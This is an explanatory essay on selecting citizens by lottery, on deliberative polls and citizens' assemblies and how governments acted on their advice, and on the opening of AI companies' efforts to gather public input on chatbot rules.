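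Organisers who use LEXIMIN can also hold the draw in public. For a panel in Michigan, they turned the algorithm's output into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines. Volunteers could check their chance of selection by looking up how many panels they were on, so someone on 47 panels had a 4.7% chance. ICANN's members could not check the count of their votes.

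LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) gives this as the reason it is so vulnerable to manipulation. In the example above, a graduate who hid their degree would raise their chance from 6% to about 24%. If organisers take volunteers' word for their traits, an identity test that only confirms each person exists would not catch this.

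The program also chooses from a small number of possible panels, so some volunteers may nearly always be selected together, or never selected together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every valid panel the same chance. Drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas would achieve this but take far too long. The paper's faster program gets the same result, and it worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries. Individual chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, but the panels tend to include a wider range of combinations of traits, and it is harder to predict whom to bribe.

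### The enthusiasm that quotas miss

All these programs allocate seats among volunteers, so they can make the selected volunteers resemble the people who ignored the invitation letter only on the traits that the organisers measure.

Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, a quarter of whom are keen on the subject, and that 8% of the keen people and 2% of the others accept.

| Group | Invited | Acceptance rate | Volunteers | Share of invited | Share of volunteers |
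|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 2,500 | 8% | 200 | 25% | 57% |
| Not keen | 7,500 | 2% | 150 | 75% | 43% |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.5% | 350 | 100% | 100% |

If keen people are equally common among men and women, old and young, graduates and non-graduates, a panel of 100 that matches the population on all these traits will still have about 57 keen members instead of 25. If 80% of keen people and 40% of the others favour a new rule, the public is evenly split, but about 63% of the panel will support it. That 13-point error is larger than the 10-point margin of error for a sample of 100. Inviting ten times as many people would not help, because the larger pool would have the same mix.

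Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues suggested correcting for this by giving each volunteer a chance of selection inversely proportional to how likely similar people are to accept. In the example, volunteers who are not keen would have a 50% chance of a seat and keen ones 12.5%. The panel would then have 75 people who are not keen and 25 who are, as in the population. Organisers do not know who threw the letter away, so the researchers compared the British volunteers with a general population survey, and estimated that people with more education, older people and city dwellers were more likely to accept. This method works for traits that both the response form and the survey record, which often do not include keenness.

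The British climate assembly asked volunteers how worried they were about climate change. Only four of the 1,715 were "not at all concerned". In proportion to its size, that group should have had 6.5 seats on the panel, so it would have been underrepresented even if all four had been chosen. If the invitations also reached the group in proportion to its size, about 3,500 of its members got a letter and roughly one in 900 volunteered, compared with one in 35 of everyone invited.

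*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people interested in politics were also more willing to take part in deliberation, while money, time and education together made no difference. In the British data, however, education had the strongest effect. The results may differ because saying in a survey that you would take part is easier than giving up several weekends to do it.

Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post on the LEXIMIN paper, doubts that quotas can make up for a very unrepresentative pool. Quotas can correct for any attitude the organisers ask about, if enough people on each side volunteer. The Manchester panel had quotas for climate concern and political views. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* notes that few assemblies have selected on political views and that some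 have ended up politically lopsided as a result. But each added quota is another choice for the organisers, who may not think of the attitude that matters most.

### A weekend in Dallas

A sample of the public can still know little about the subject. One vote among millions almost never decides the result, so most people have little reason to study a policy before voting on it. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think if they had the time, the information and a reason to use them.

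America in One Room, a poll held in Dallas in September 2019, shows how the method works. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes each step. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its standing survey panel. Before the voters had read or discussed anything, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). This first survey is an ordinary opinion poll that gives the researchers a baseline for measuring change.

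The participants then received a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee and experts who disagreed with one another had checked it. In Dallas the organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, so that nobody could choose to sit with like-minded friends. Trained moderators made sure the groups covered the arguments on both sides, and kept their own opinions to themselves. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views, and could send factual queries to neutral fact-checkers.

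On Sunday the participants answered the original questions again, in confidence. The groups never voted or tried to agree, which is the main difference from a citizens' assembly. All but three people stayed to the end.

Meanwhile, 844 other voters answered both surveys without the briefing or the discussions. This control group shows how much opinion would have moved anyway, for instance because of the news. The comparison is not perfect, since the people in Dallas had agreed to give up a long weekend and may have been keener. But the two groups did not differ significantly beforehand on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, according to a follow-up study by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*

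The control group's views barely changed, while some of the participants' views changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The share of Republicans who would let people stay if they had been brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats' support for some of the most ambitious redistribution plans fell, in certain cases by about 40 points. On average, participants moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy.

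### Texas, Mongolia and South Korea

Nobody had to act on the Dallas results. Elsewhere, companies and governments have used deliberative polls to help make actual decisions.

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities in Texas polled their customers about future sources of power. State rules required utilities to consult the public before building or buying new capacity, and the regulator wanted scientific samples of people who had been given a chance to learn about the subject (UT Austin, *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources*, 1998). About 175 to 250 customers took part in each poll. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) gives the margin of error as 6 to 7 points, which is close to what the standard formula gives for samples of that size.

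Customers' choices changed, though their basic values hardly did. After the discussions, fewer people in many polls wanted renewable energy to come first, and more people in every poll put saving energy first. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 of the group discussions, thought customers had realised that renewables could not yet meet all their needs and that saving energy was cheap. The customers still wanted more renewables than they had. In Houston, the share who thought their utility should use "much more" renewable energy rose from 33% to 53%, according to EDF, an environmental advocacy group. The median amount customers said they would pay for renewable energy each month varied by utility, and the range rose from $1–$5 to $1.50–$6.50.

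Texas built more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity over the next few years, and in 1999 its legislature required electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewables by 2009. The polls were one of several causes, as Lehr and colleagues acknowledge. Texas also has a lot of wind, and the technology was getting cheaper. But the utilities and the regulator had not expected the poll results, and both became more interested in renewables after hearing them. It probably helped that the same pattern appeared eight times, with different customers and speakers.

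Since 2017, Mongolian law has required parliament to hold a deliberative poll before it can consider certain changes to the constitution. Recruitment for the first poll went far better than is usual in Britain. Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017), in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*, report that the statistical office visited 1,568 randomly selected households and completed interviews in 96% of them. It invited 785 of the interviewees, and 669 (85%) came to the capital and stayed for the whole weekend. With acceptance this high, keen people cannot crowd out the rest as they do in the worked case.

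Support for a second chamber of parliament fell from 61% to 30%, and support for limiting presidents to a single six-year term fell from 61.5% to 41%. Support for letting the prime minister appoint and dismiss ministers rose from 57% to 73%. One of the main parties had favoured a second chamber, and the other an indirectly elected president. Both ideas were unpopular, and the draft amendment that followed included neither.

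The sample was excellent, but the agenda was open to question. In *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform* (2017), the Mongolian law professor Odonkhuu objected that the ruling party had chosen the themes and appointed every member of the council in charge. He also said that some questions were leading, that the briefing booklet was biased towards a powerful new inspection body, and that people received it only on the day. Fishkin and Zandanshatar replied that two of the questions he quoted were not in the questionnaire, and that the booklet set out arguments for and against each of the 18 proposals side by side. They said people had received it "either before the weekend or on arrival", which partly concedes his point about timing. They credited working groups from several parties with the initial agenda, but did not dispute who had appointed the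 council. Neither was neutral, since Fishkin invented the method and Zandanshatar was the member of parliament who had proposed the law.

The participants' own ratings are mixed. More than nine in ten said everyone had had a chance to speak, but 17% thought their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. In Dallas, over 90% had strongly rejected that suggestion.

Mongolia's parliament amended the constitution in November 2019, and a second national poll contributed to another amendment (Stanford's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*). For the second poll, in February 2023, the council drew on about 600 suggestions from experts and almost 500 from the public and organisations (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll*). That gave outsiders more influence over the agenda,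 although the council still decided what to put to the participants.

In 2017 South Korea's government used a similar process to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A committee surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 of those willing to attend. It balanced the group by sex, age and, unusually, opinion on the reactors, which dealt with the most obvious form of self-selection. The participants studied the subject for about a month before a final three-day meeting, and 471 completed the process.

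At first, 36.6% wanted to complete the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop construction and 35.8% were undecided. When they had to choose at the end, 59.5% supported completion and 40.5% opposed it. The margin of error for 471 people is about 4.5 points, so the majority was clear, and the government resumed construction.

Opinion moved less than these figures suggest. Of the people who had a view at the start, 57% already favoured completion, so the undecided seem to have split roughly as everyone else did. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. They evidently saw a difference between finishing two reactors already under construction and planning new ones.

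### Do discussions drive people apart?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make groups more extreme. When a group already leans one way, its members hear mostly arguments for that side and adjust their views to fit in. If this happened in deliberative polls, the second survey would show the effects of group pressure instead of careful thought.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that the method removes both causes. Random groups and a balanced briefing supply arguments from each side, and participants have no one to impress when they answer a confidential questionnaire. The Dallas results support this reply. Of the 47 proposals, 26 sharply divided the parties beforehand, and the parties were significantly closer on 20 of these afterwards. Even Republicans who had given the refugee proposal the full 10 points averaged 6.5 by the end.

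That last figure may overstate the effect of deliberation, because people who start at 10 can only move down, and a few would do so in any repeated survey. But nearly all the changes on immigration remained significant when the researchers compared them with the control group. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in clean energy, however, the average difference between the parties grew slightly.

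Sunstein could still be right about most political talk, since Americans seldom discuss immigration with a dozen strangers and a neutral moderator. The results show that careful design can prevent polarisation, so a careless or dishonest organiser could bring it back.

### Who does the talking

Quotas can ensure that enough people without degrees take part, but they cannot stop graduates from doing most of the talking. In Mongolia, 92.5% of participants agreed that members of their group had taken part "relatively equally". This is reassuring, but participants may have been polite about their group, and equal speaking time does not guarantee equal influence.

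Some evidence suggests that less educated participants are not passive. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that the Dallas weekend had its largest lasting effect on political engagement among people who began knowing the least about politics. In Texas, better-educated customers were more likely to want everybody to share the cost of renewable energy, especially after the discussions, so the less educated had not just adopted the better-educated customers' opinion. But a less comfortable explanation is that the briefings and expert sessions worked better for people used to learning that way.

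### Ten months later

The Dallas researchers surveyed the same people again in July 2020. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from most liberal to most conservative. The scores had moved most of the way back by July, and once the researchers took the control group into account, there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy views.

They answer that this hardly matters for a consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think when the arguments are fresh. Memories naturally fade once people return to their usual friends and news. This defence is fair if the authorities act soon, but weaker if they take two years, as Mongolia's parliament did, because by then they may be acting on a view the participants no longer hold.

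The Texas evidence is more encouraging. More than a year after its poll, one utility asked the participants about a plan to add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills to pay for a wind farm. They found it acceptable and thought the company might do even more. However, the plan was specific and very cheap, so their response does not show that their other opinions had lasted.

One effect of the Dallas weekend did persist. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group but by 28.2 points among the participants. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening", since participants followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their own opinions. They found no sign that the difference arose because certain kinds of people had dropped out. Still, the effect is very large for one weekend, especially as the policy views that might have explained it had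 mostly reverted. Other experiments would need to replicate it before anyone relied on it. If the effect is real, a sponsor who meant only to consult people could also change how they vote.

### Whether the new opinions are better

Some observers in Texas suspected that charismatic speakers or pressure within the groups had swayed the customers. But the results were similar under different speakers, which counts against the influence of charisma, and the customers filled in their questionnaires privately, which counts against group pressure.

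Better evidence comes from the reasons behind a change. As support for a second chamber collapsed in Mongolia, the share of people who believed it would effectively supervise the lower house fell from 70% to 38%. More people also came to think that the same parties would control both chambers. The participants had apparently thought about what the chamber would do and changed their vote accordingly. The Texans' switch to saving energy makes sense in the same way.

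An opinion can be well reasoned and still rest on a one-sided briefing. If Odonkhuu was right about the inspection body, participants who read the booklet carefully would have been more misled than those who skimmed it. Outsiders can check a briefing for factual errors, but they have no similar test for whether it gave the right weight to jobs or clean air. Organisers can at most let opponents write their own side of the case. The advisory committees in Texas did roughly this, since they included rival interests and had to make the material balanced without having to agree.

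A well-informed panel can still leave the authorities with a political problem, because the rest of the public has missed the discussion. Some people in Texas argued that the first survey was the better guide to how the public would react, since most customers would see the higher bills without having heard the arguments for them. Organisers have tried to reach the wider public through television. Mongolia broadcast the experts' answers live, and local stations filmed the Texas meetings. But Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, people who received only the information changed their views little or not at all, so watching the experts at home is unlikely to have the same effect as a weekend of discussion.

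## Citizens' assemblies and what governments did with their advice

Members of a citizens' assembly draft a report together and vote on it, whereas participants in a deliberative poll finish by each filling in a questionnaire alone. An assembly also takes much longer. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a large one as about 100 people deliberating over about 20 days, compared with a single weekend in Dallas. Members first hear from experts and interested parties, then discuss the subject in small groups with a facilitator, and finally agree on recommendations.

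Members who write their own proposals can come up with ideas that no questionnaire would have included. The French philosopher Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, therefore regards deliberative polls as merely interactive surveys. But joint drafting may bring back the group pressure that Fishkin tried to prevent with confidential questionnaires. Assembly members bargain over texts for months and get to know one another well. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of assemblies' proposals had more than 90% approval. Good arguments could explain this agreement, but so could a reluctance to vote down a friend's work.

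### Two assemblies that led to referendums

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly whether to keep its electoral system or replace it. The governing party had little reason to want a change. In 2001 it had won 77 of the 79 seats, even though 42% of the vote went to its opponents.

Officials drew 15,800 names at random from the voters' list, according to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *History of the Citizens' Assembly*. From these they selected 158 members, two for each electoral district, and the cabinet then added two Aboriginal members from the same pool. The members spent six weekends learning about electoral systems. They then held 50 public hearings, received 1,603 written submissions and met for another six weekends to decide. Only one sitting member resigned in eleven months.

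*Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the final report of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, recommended the single transferable vote. Voters would rank the candidates, as ICANN's members did in 2000, but each district would elect several of them. The referendum question asked whether to adopt the system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly", so politicians could not weaken it before the vote.

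The law still set a high threshold, requiring the proposal to win 60% of the vote and majorities in 48 of the 79 districts. It won majorities in 77 districts but only 57.69% of the vote, so it failed (Elections BC, 2005). Few governments in the province's history had won even half the vote. The threshold protected the existing system, much as Facebook's turnout rule protected the company's plans, though there is a case for requiring a large majority to change rules that apply to every party.

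The province voted on the proposal again in 2009, and support fell to 39.1%, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia. The citizens' assembly had disbanded in December 2004, so it could not defend its work as a body in either campaign.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 members and a judge as chair. Parliament gave it several subjects, starting with the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. After five weekends, 64% of the members who voted wanted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

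The assembly probably did not change politicians' minds about the law. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making* (Pfeffer 2026), a dissertation on climate assemblies, explains that Irish politicians widely accepted the need for change but feared a backlash from voters. The assembly let them share the blame. This was useful because the issue had been stuck for decades, but the case is weaker evidence that a government would follow advice it disliked.

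Irish voters have not always agreed with assemblies. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, count three referendums that followed Irish assemblies, and voters backed the members' recommendations in two of them. In 2024 voters also rejected two amendments on family and care that originated in a later assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the wording.

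### France and the promise of "no filter"

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had a stronger mandate than most assemblies. It followed the Yellow Vest protests, which began in 2018 partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. President Macron promised to pass the members' proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government. In return, he asked for proposals that were ready to become law.

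The prime minister asked 150 randomly chosen people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven sessions over nine months and had their own legal advisers to help with drafting. In June 2020 they approved 149 proposals. A week later Macron rejected three of them: a 4% tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the constitution's preamble. He promised to support the other 146.

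There are several rival counts of what the government did with the convention's proposals. The government published its own, which Natura Sciences reported in early 2021. Réseau Action Climat, a network of French environmental groups, compared the government's list with what the members had asked for (CDURABLE.info's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020)). The members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith later assessed it independently in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (2025). Pfeffer and his co-authors asked the harder question of whether policy would have been different if the convention had never met.

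| Who counted | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French government, early 2021 | Proposals it had acted on or was acting on | 75 implemented, 71 under way |
| Réseau Action Climat, December 2020 | How well the measures matched the members' requests | About 30 of 51 fell far short |
| Convention members, February 2021 | Satisfaction with the government's follow-up | 3.3 out of 10 on average |
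| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | Proposals implemented, as written or modified | 20% as written, 51% modified |
| Pfeffer, 2026 | Proposals that influenced a policy decision | About one in three |

The government's two figures add up to 146, so it counted every proposal that Macron had not vetoed as done or on the way. It could do this by defining action loosely. For example, the members wanted to promote compostable packaging made from plants, and Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* records that the government pointed to €80 million to help towns collect and process food and garden waste.

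The members' grade has its own bias. About 20 of the 96 people who gave a grade seem to have voted zero on many questions, regardless of what the government had done. Without them, the average would have been about 4.2, still a poor mark.

The last two counts are compatible, because a government can implement a proposal that it was going to adopt anyway, and such a proposal has had no influence. Pfeffer's figure is therefore the better measure of the convention's power, though it is harder to establish because it depends on judging what would have happened otherwise. Even where proposals did have influence, the government had often weakened them first. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed proposals. They also found that some of the proposals were new to the political debate, so the convention did more than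 endorse existing plans.

### How often the advice changes policy

The French convention is one of many such exercises. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 processes between 1979 and 2023 in which public authorities in 28 countries asked randomly selected people for recommendations. They involved more than 80,000 people, or about 112 per process. The annual number of processes peaked at 62 in 2021. Of the 148 held from 2021 to 2023, 70% were local or regional, and 41% dealt with the environment. The total includes much smaller exercises than the French one, since the OECD's minimum length is one full day.

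The number of assemblies is a poor measure of their influence because it includes those that governments ignored. Giraudet and colleagues judged in 2022 that most had been inconsequential, with politicians picking the recommendations they liked, but considered Ireland an important exception.

Pfeffer's study is the most careful test so far. He and his co-authors followed 488 recommendations from climate assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and the city-state of Berlin. They used more than 400 documents, along with interviews and surveys of people including the officials drafting the policies. For each recommendation, they asked what the government would have done without it. They found no influence in three of the six cases and very little in two others. Nearly all the influence they found was in France.

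The government rejected or did not respond to about six in ten of the recommendations that had no influence. The other four in ten added little to what it was already doing or planning. Of all the recommendations, 67% went further than existing policy and only one was less ambitious, so the members had not simply been timid.

Pfeffer attributes the difference between France and the others mainly to political backing. Macron had staked his reputation on the convention and told his ministers to draft laws based on its work. Campaigners with no official role organised Germany's assembly. Parliaments set up the British and Scottish ones, but the governments that would have to act had not asked for them. Austria's government commissioned its assembly, but the coalition partners then fell out over it. Six cases are too few to separate political backing from other causes, such as the protests that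 preceded the French convention. All six also dealt with climate policy, where following the advice is often expensive.

The OECD's figures do not cover cost. The French convention was budgeted at €4.5 million but cost €6.7 million, or about €42,000 for each of its 159 official participants, some of whom joined as replacements. Their basic daily allowances made up less than 4% of the total, and logistics and facilitators cost far more. The convention cost much more than ICANN's whole election, even after adjusting for inflation. But it cost only about ten cents per French resident, and an assembly of the same size would not need many more staff to represent a country ten times as large.

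### Steering an assembly without packing it

An honest lottery keeps a company or party from filling an assembly's seats with supporters, so one that wants control has to get it through the question, the experts, the facilitators or the sponsor. The French convention provides unusually good evidence on all four because 30 researchers were allowed to observe it and recorded what they saw.

The question set for the members before they met was how to reach the 40% target, so whether it was the right target was not up for discussion. Pfeffer points out that people asked for solutions are unlikely to recommend doing less. The governance committee, which ran the convention, then divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption and production. All of these concern how people use energy, so the members hardly discussed how France should generate it or the future of its nuclear power stations.

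The committee also chose most of the outside speakers. This gave it considerable influence, because 92% of the members who answered a survey at the end named the outside experts among their most important sources. Giraudet and colleagues found that the committee did not always explain its choices or distinguish academics from advocates, and that it turned down some members' requests for particular experts. Speakers with different views took turns instead of challenging one another's evidence.

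Facilitators and voting rules can shape an outcome even when everyone behaves well. In France, the facilitators preferred building consensus to holding interim votes, and members learned the rules for the final vote only a few hours beforehand. They voted on 44 blocks of proposals, so a member could reject one measure only by rejecting its whole block. Each member had helped write only about a fifth of the proposals. Nearly every block passed with at least 85% support, but under these rules that is weak evidence that members liked every measure in a block.

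Members also resisted the organisers. The committee had wanted them to discuss the carbon tax, and a majority of those surveyed at the first session favoured raising it. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted the economists who had come to explain it, and the assembly never returned to the subject. By the final session, 57% of those voting supported a five-year pause before any discussion of an increase. The members had asserted their independence, but a few determined people had also taken a subject away from everyone else. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers strongly framed the debate but left the members free to choose. That seems fair, though organisers who choose the question well have little need to interfere later.

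The sponsor has the last and easiest opportunity to influence the result, since it can adopt the advice it likes and quietly drop the rest. It can also benefit from an assembly even when the advice has little effect. As premier of South Australia, Jay Weatherill made citizens' juries part of a style of government he called "debate-and-decide". Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* reports that some of the juries' recommendations became law and that the approach helped him politically.

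In *Political embedding of climate assemblies*, Pfeffer and Newig (2025) suggest welcoming some of this strategic use. They have a point, because a politician with nothing to gain from an assembly has little reason to follow its advice. But somebody still has to stop the sponsor from asking the assembly only convenient questions.

East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking region, lets citizens choose the questions that its assemblies study. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent council of 24 randomly selected people who serve for 18 months. The council chooses a subject, convenes a separate assembly of up to 50 people to study it, and then monitors what politicians do with the recommendations. Parliament can reject any or all of the recommendations, but it has to debate them in public and give reasons for each rejection.

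The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, so its politicians may find it harder than ministers in Paris do to avoid the people they have disappointed. Kyi and colleagues mention that larger places, such as Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen, are also trying permanent bodies. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports that the number of permanent arrangements rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023.

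### An assembly for the whole world

The Global Assembly of 2021 came closest to doing by lottery what ICANN had tried to do by election. Its organisers, a group of civil society organisations, had no list of the world's population to draw from, so they had a computer pick 100 points on a map at random, giving densely populated areas a better chance. Organisations near each point then recruited a few candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population on traits such as age, sex and education.

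The members spent 68 hours online that autumn, with interpreters, discussing how to respond to the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. They presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

The method avoided some of ICANN's worst problems. Local organisations could find people in person and help them get online, so nobody had to wait for a letter that might be addressed in the wrong alphabet. China and India had seats in proportion to their populations, regardless of how many of their citizens had heard of the assembly. But recruiters had much discretion over whom to approach, and a recruiter who stops people in a market will miss those who never go there. The assembly had one member for roughly every 80 million people, so most countries had none.

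The assembly was weakest in its influence on governments. Its declaration had no formal place in the negotiations, and no government had promised to act on it. In British Columbia, the legislature could order a referendum on the proposal from that province's citizens' assembly, but no global body has equivalent authority.

Bürgerrat's *Citizens' assemblies worldwide* lists further global assemblies on food systems and on the ocean, as well as several European Union panels, whose members come from many countries and work through interpreters. One of these panels brought together about 150 people in the spring of 2025 to advise the European Commission on the next EU budget. The Commission has real authority and had asked for the advice, whereas no such body in Glasgow had asked the Global Assembly for its advice. However, the Commission only proposes the budget, which national governments and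 the European Parliament then negotiate, so even a recommendation that the Commission accepts may still be dropped.

### Should an assembly have power?

Most assemblies only advise, so they lack influence. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks it would be a mistake to fix this by letting them decide, even if the assemblies worked perfectly.

Supporters of assemblies say that the members resemble the public and think about the question more carefully than the public can. Lafont objects that this careful thinking undermines the resemblance. The members may start out with the same opinions as everyone else, but if months of study change their minds, their conclusions are no longer what the public thinks.

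Lafont sees citizens' assemblies as "democratic shortcuts" when they replace public debate, because people outside the assembly then have to defer to it blindly. Suppose an assembly supports a carbon tax, and a woman who opposes the tax has to accept the decision. She did not choose the members, cannot vote them out, and has not heard the arguments that persuaded them. The assembly included people like her, but some of them may have ended up in the minority, and she cannot tell which side she would have joined. Lafont would use assemblies to start a public debate, so that outsiders have a chance to be persuaded too.

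The French convention provides some support for her worry. Its members could ask for a referendum on their proposals, and prominent organisers encouraged them to. They voted against a referendum on nearly all of the proposals, by majorities of 60% to 80%. One common argument was that the public would be less "enlightened" than they had become. Others had reasons other than condescension, such as fearing that people would vote on Macron instead of the proposals, or dreading having to campaign.

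An assembly with the final say would have no elected body above it. This distinguishes it from juries and central banks, which a defender of assemblies could cite as bodies people already defer to. Juries apply laws that elected politicians have made, and parliaments can change a central bank's mandate.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that randomly selected citizens should have real legislative power. Elections tend to favour people who are confident, well connected or prominent, whereas a lottery gives everybody the same chance to govern. She also believes that a varied group can make better decisions than a group of able people who think alike, because its members notice different problems. Anyone who voted for a losing candidate already has to obey laws made by people they did not choose.

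This last reply is only partly convincing. A losing voter had a vote and will get another, while someone the lottery passes over may never be asked. The chance to govern is also less equal than it sounds if, as in Britain, only about 3% of those invited volunteer. The argument from variety is stronger, but it depends on members hearing a good range of evidence, and in France a committee controlled most of the evidence they heard.

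Landemore and Lafont disagree less about practice than these arguments suggest. Giraudet and colleagues, a group that includes Landemore, place her among the theorists who would combine assemblies with referendums. A referendum gives everyone a chance to reject the assembly's proposal, which meets most of Lafont's objection. But it also leaves the final decision to people who have not studied the subject, so what the assembly learned helps only if voters pay attention to it. A worldwide referendum would also need a global electoral roll, which ICANN never managed to compile.

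An assembly could also have powers short of making law. Pfeffer lists the right to delay a bill, to veto it or to put a subject on parliament's agenda. Delay and agenda-setting seem the most promising, because they would make an assembly hard to ignore while leaving the decision with politicians whom voters can remove. But more power would give interest groups more reason to lobby the members. Members meet for months and some become well known, so these groups would have time to find them.

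### Whether outsiders accept the result

Lafont's argument is about whether people *should* defer to an assembly. Whether they actually do is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed.

Giraudet and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 French people in the spring of 2020 and another 1,000 in the autumn. At least 65% supported each measure that members had considered for a referendum. But only 42% had heard of the convention by the autumn, and of those, 74% doubted that its members were representative. The public seems to have liked the proposals without trusting the people who wrote them, which falls short of legitimacy.

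In the same surveys, only 28% of respondents in the autumn trusted randomly chosen people to deliberate productively on complex issues, yet 63% supported a permanent assembly of 150 such people with a veto over parliament. Perhaps many of them trusted parliament even less. Other surveys that Pfeffer cites found that most people do not want assemblies to decide alone.

Experiments are a cleaner test of whether an assembly can persuade outsiders. Pfeffer and two colleagues ran three surveys in the United States and one in Germany. They told randomly chosen groups of respondents that different bodies had endorsed a carbon tax. When the tax would cost households about $50 a month, an assembly's endorsement raised support, but no more than an endorsement from the government or an environmental group did. An endorsement from scientists raised support more than any of these. When the revenue would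 go to poorer households, endorsements increased both support and opposition, and the two effects cancelled out on average. In further experiments, explaining how assemblies work made them slightly more persuasive.

On this evidence, governments that only want to persuade the public could quote scientists instead and save the several million euros an assembly costs. But people who read a few sentences in a survey may react differently from people who follow a real assembly in the news for months. The experiments also measured whether an endorsement changes opinions, not whether people who still disagree will accept the result, which is a harder test.

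Pfeffer cites experiments in which people's trust in the political system rose when politicians honoured an assembly's recommendations and fell when they did not. The French convention had by far the most influence of the six he studied, but it also caused the most public discontent. Macron's promise of "no filter" gave journalists and campaigners a standard to hold him to. Their complaints pushed the government to do more, but also convinced much of the public that the convention had failed. A more modest promise might have caused less anger, but would also have put less pressure on the government to act.

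## Public input commissioned by AI companies

Since 2023, the AI companies that have consulted the public have mostly asked people how a chatbot should behave. They have kept the final decision for themselves, and none has made a promise like Macron's "no filter".

### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people and report by 20 October, 14 weeks after the winners were due to be announced.

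OpenAI suggested questions such as whether assistants should give medical advice or emotional support, and whom an image generator should depict when a user asks for "a CEO". Teams could also write their own. OpenAI limited the grants to model behaviour because it could compare a model that followed the public's rules with one that did not. The announcement said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but the grants did not cover those decisions. The results were not binding, "at least for now", and OpenAI cared more about developing methods than about the answers.

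Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the grants. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams, which then recruited their own participants. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one team produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. But a few people in each of the team's sessions thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them.

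Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single survey is a poor basis for a lasting rule. Most teams also struggled to reach people with little internet access, and some found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. These optimists viewed the models' behaviour more favourably in general. Quotas in citizens' assemblies miss the same problem of enthusiasm, but here the bias favours the sponsor.

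The main result inside OpenAI was a new "Collective Alignment" team, which was to build a system to collect public input and use it to shape the company's models.

### How Anthropic turned opinions into training rules

In October 2023 Anthropic went further and described a model it had trained on rules written by members of the public. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation in San Francisco. The experiment built on Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, the model uses these principles to critique and revise its own responses (Fortune, 2026). It also compares pairs of responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, so most principles begin "Choose the response that".

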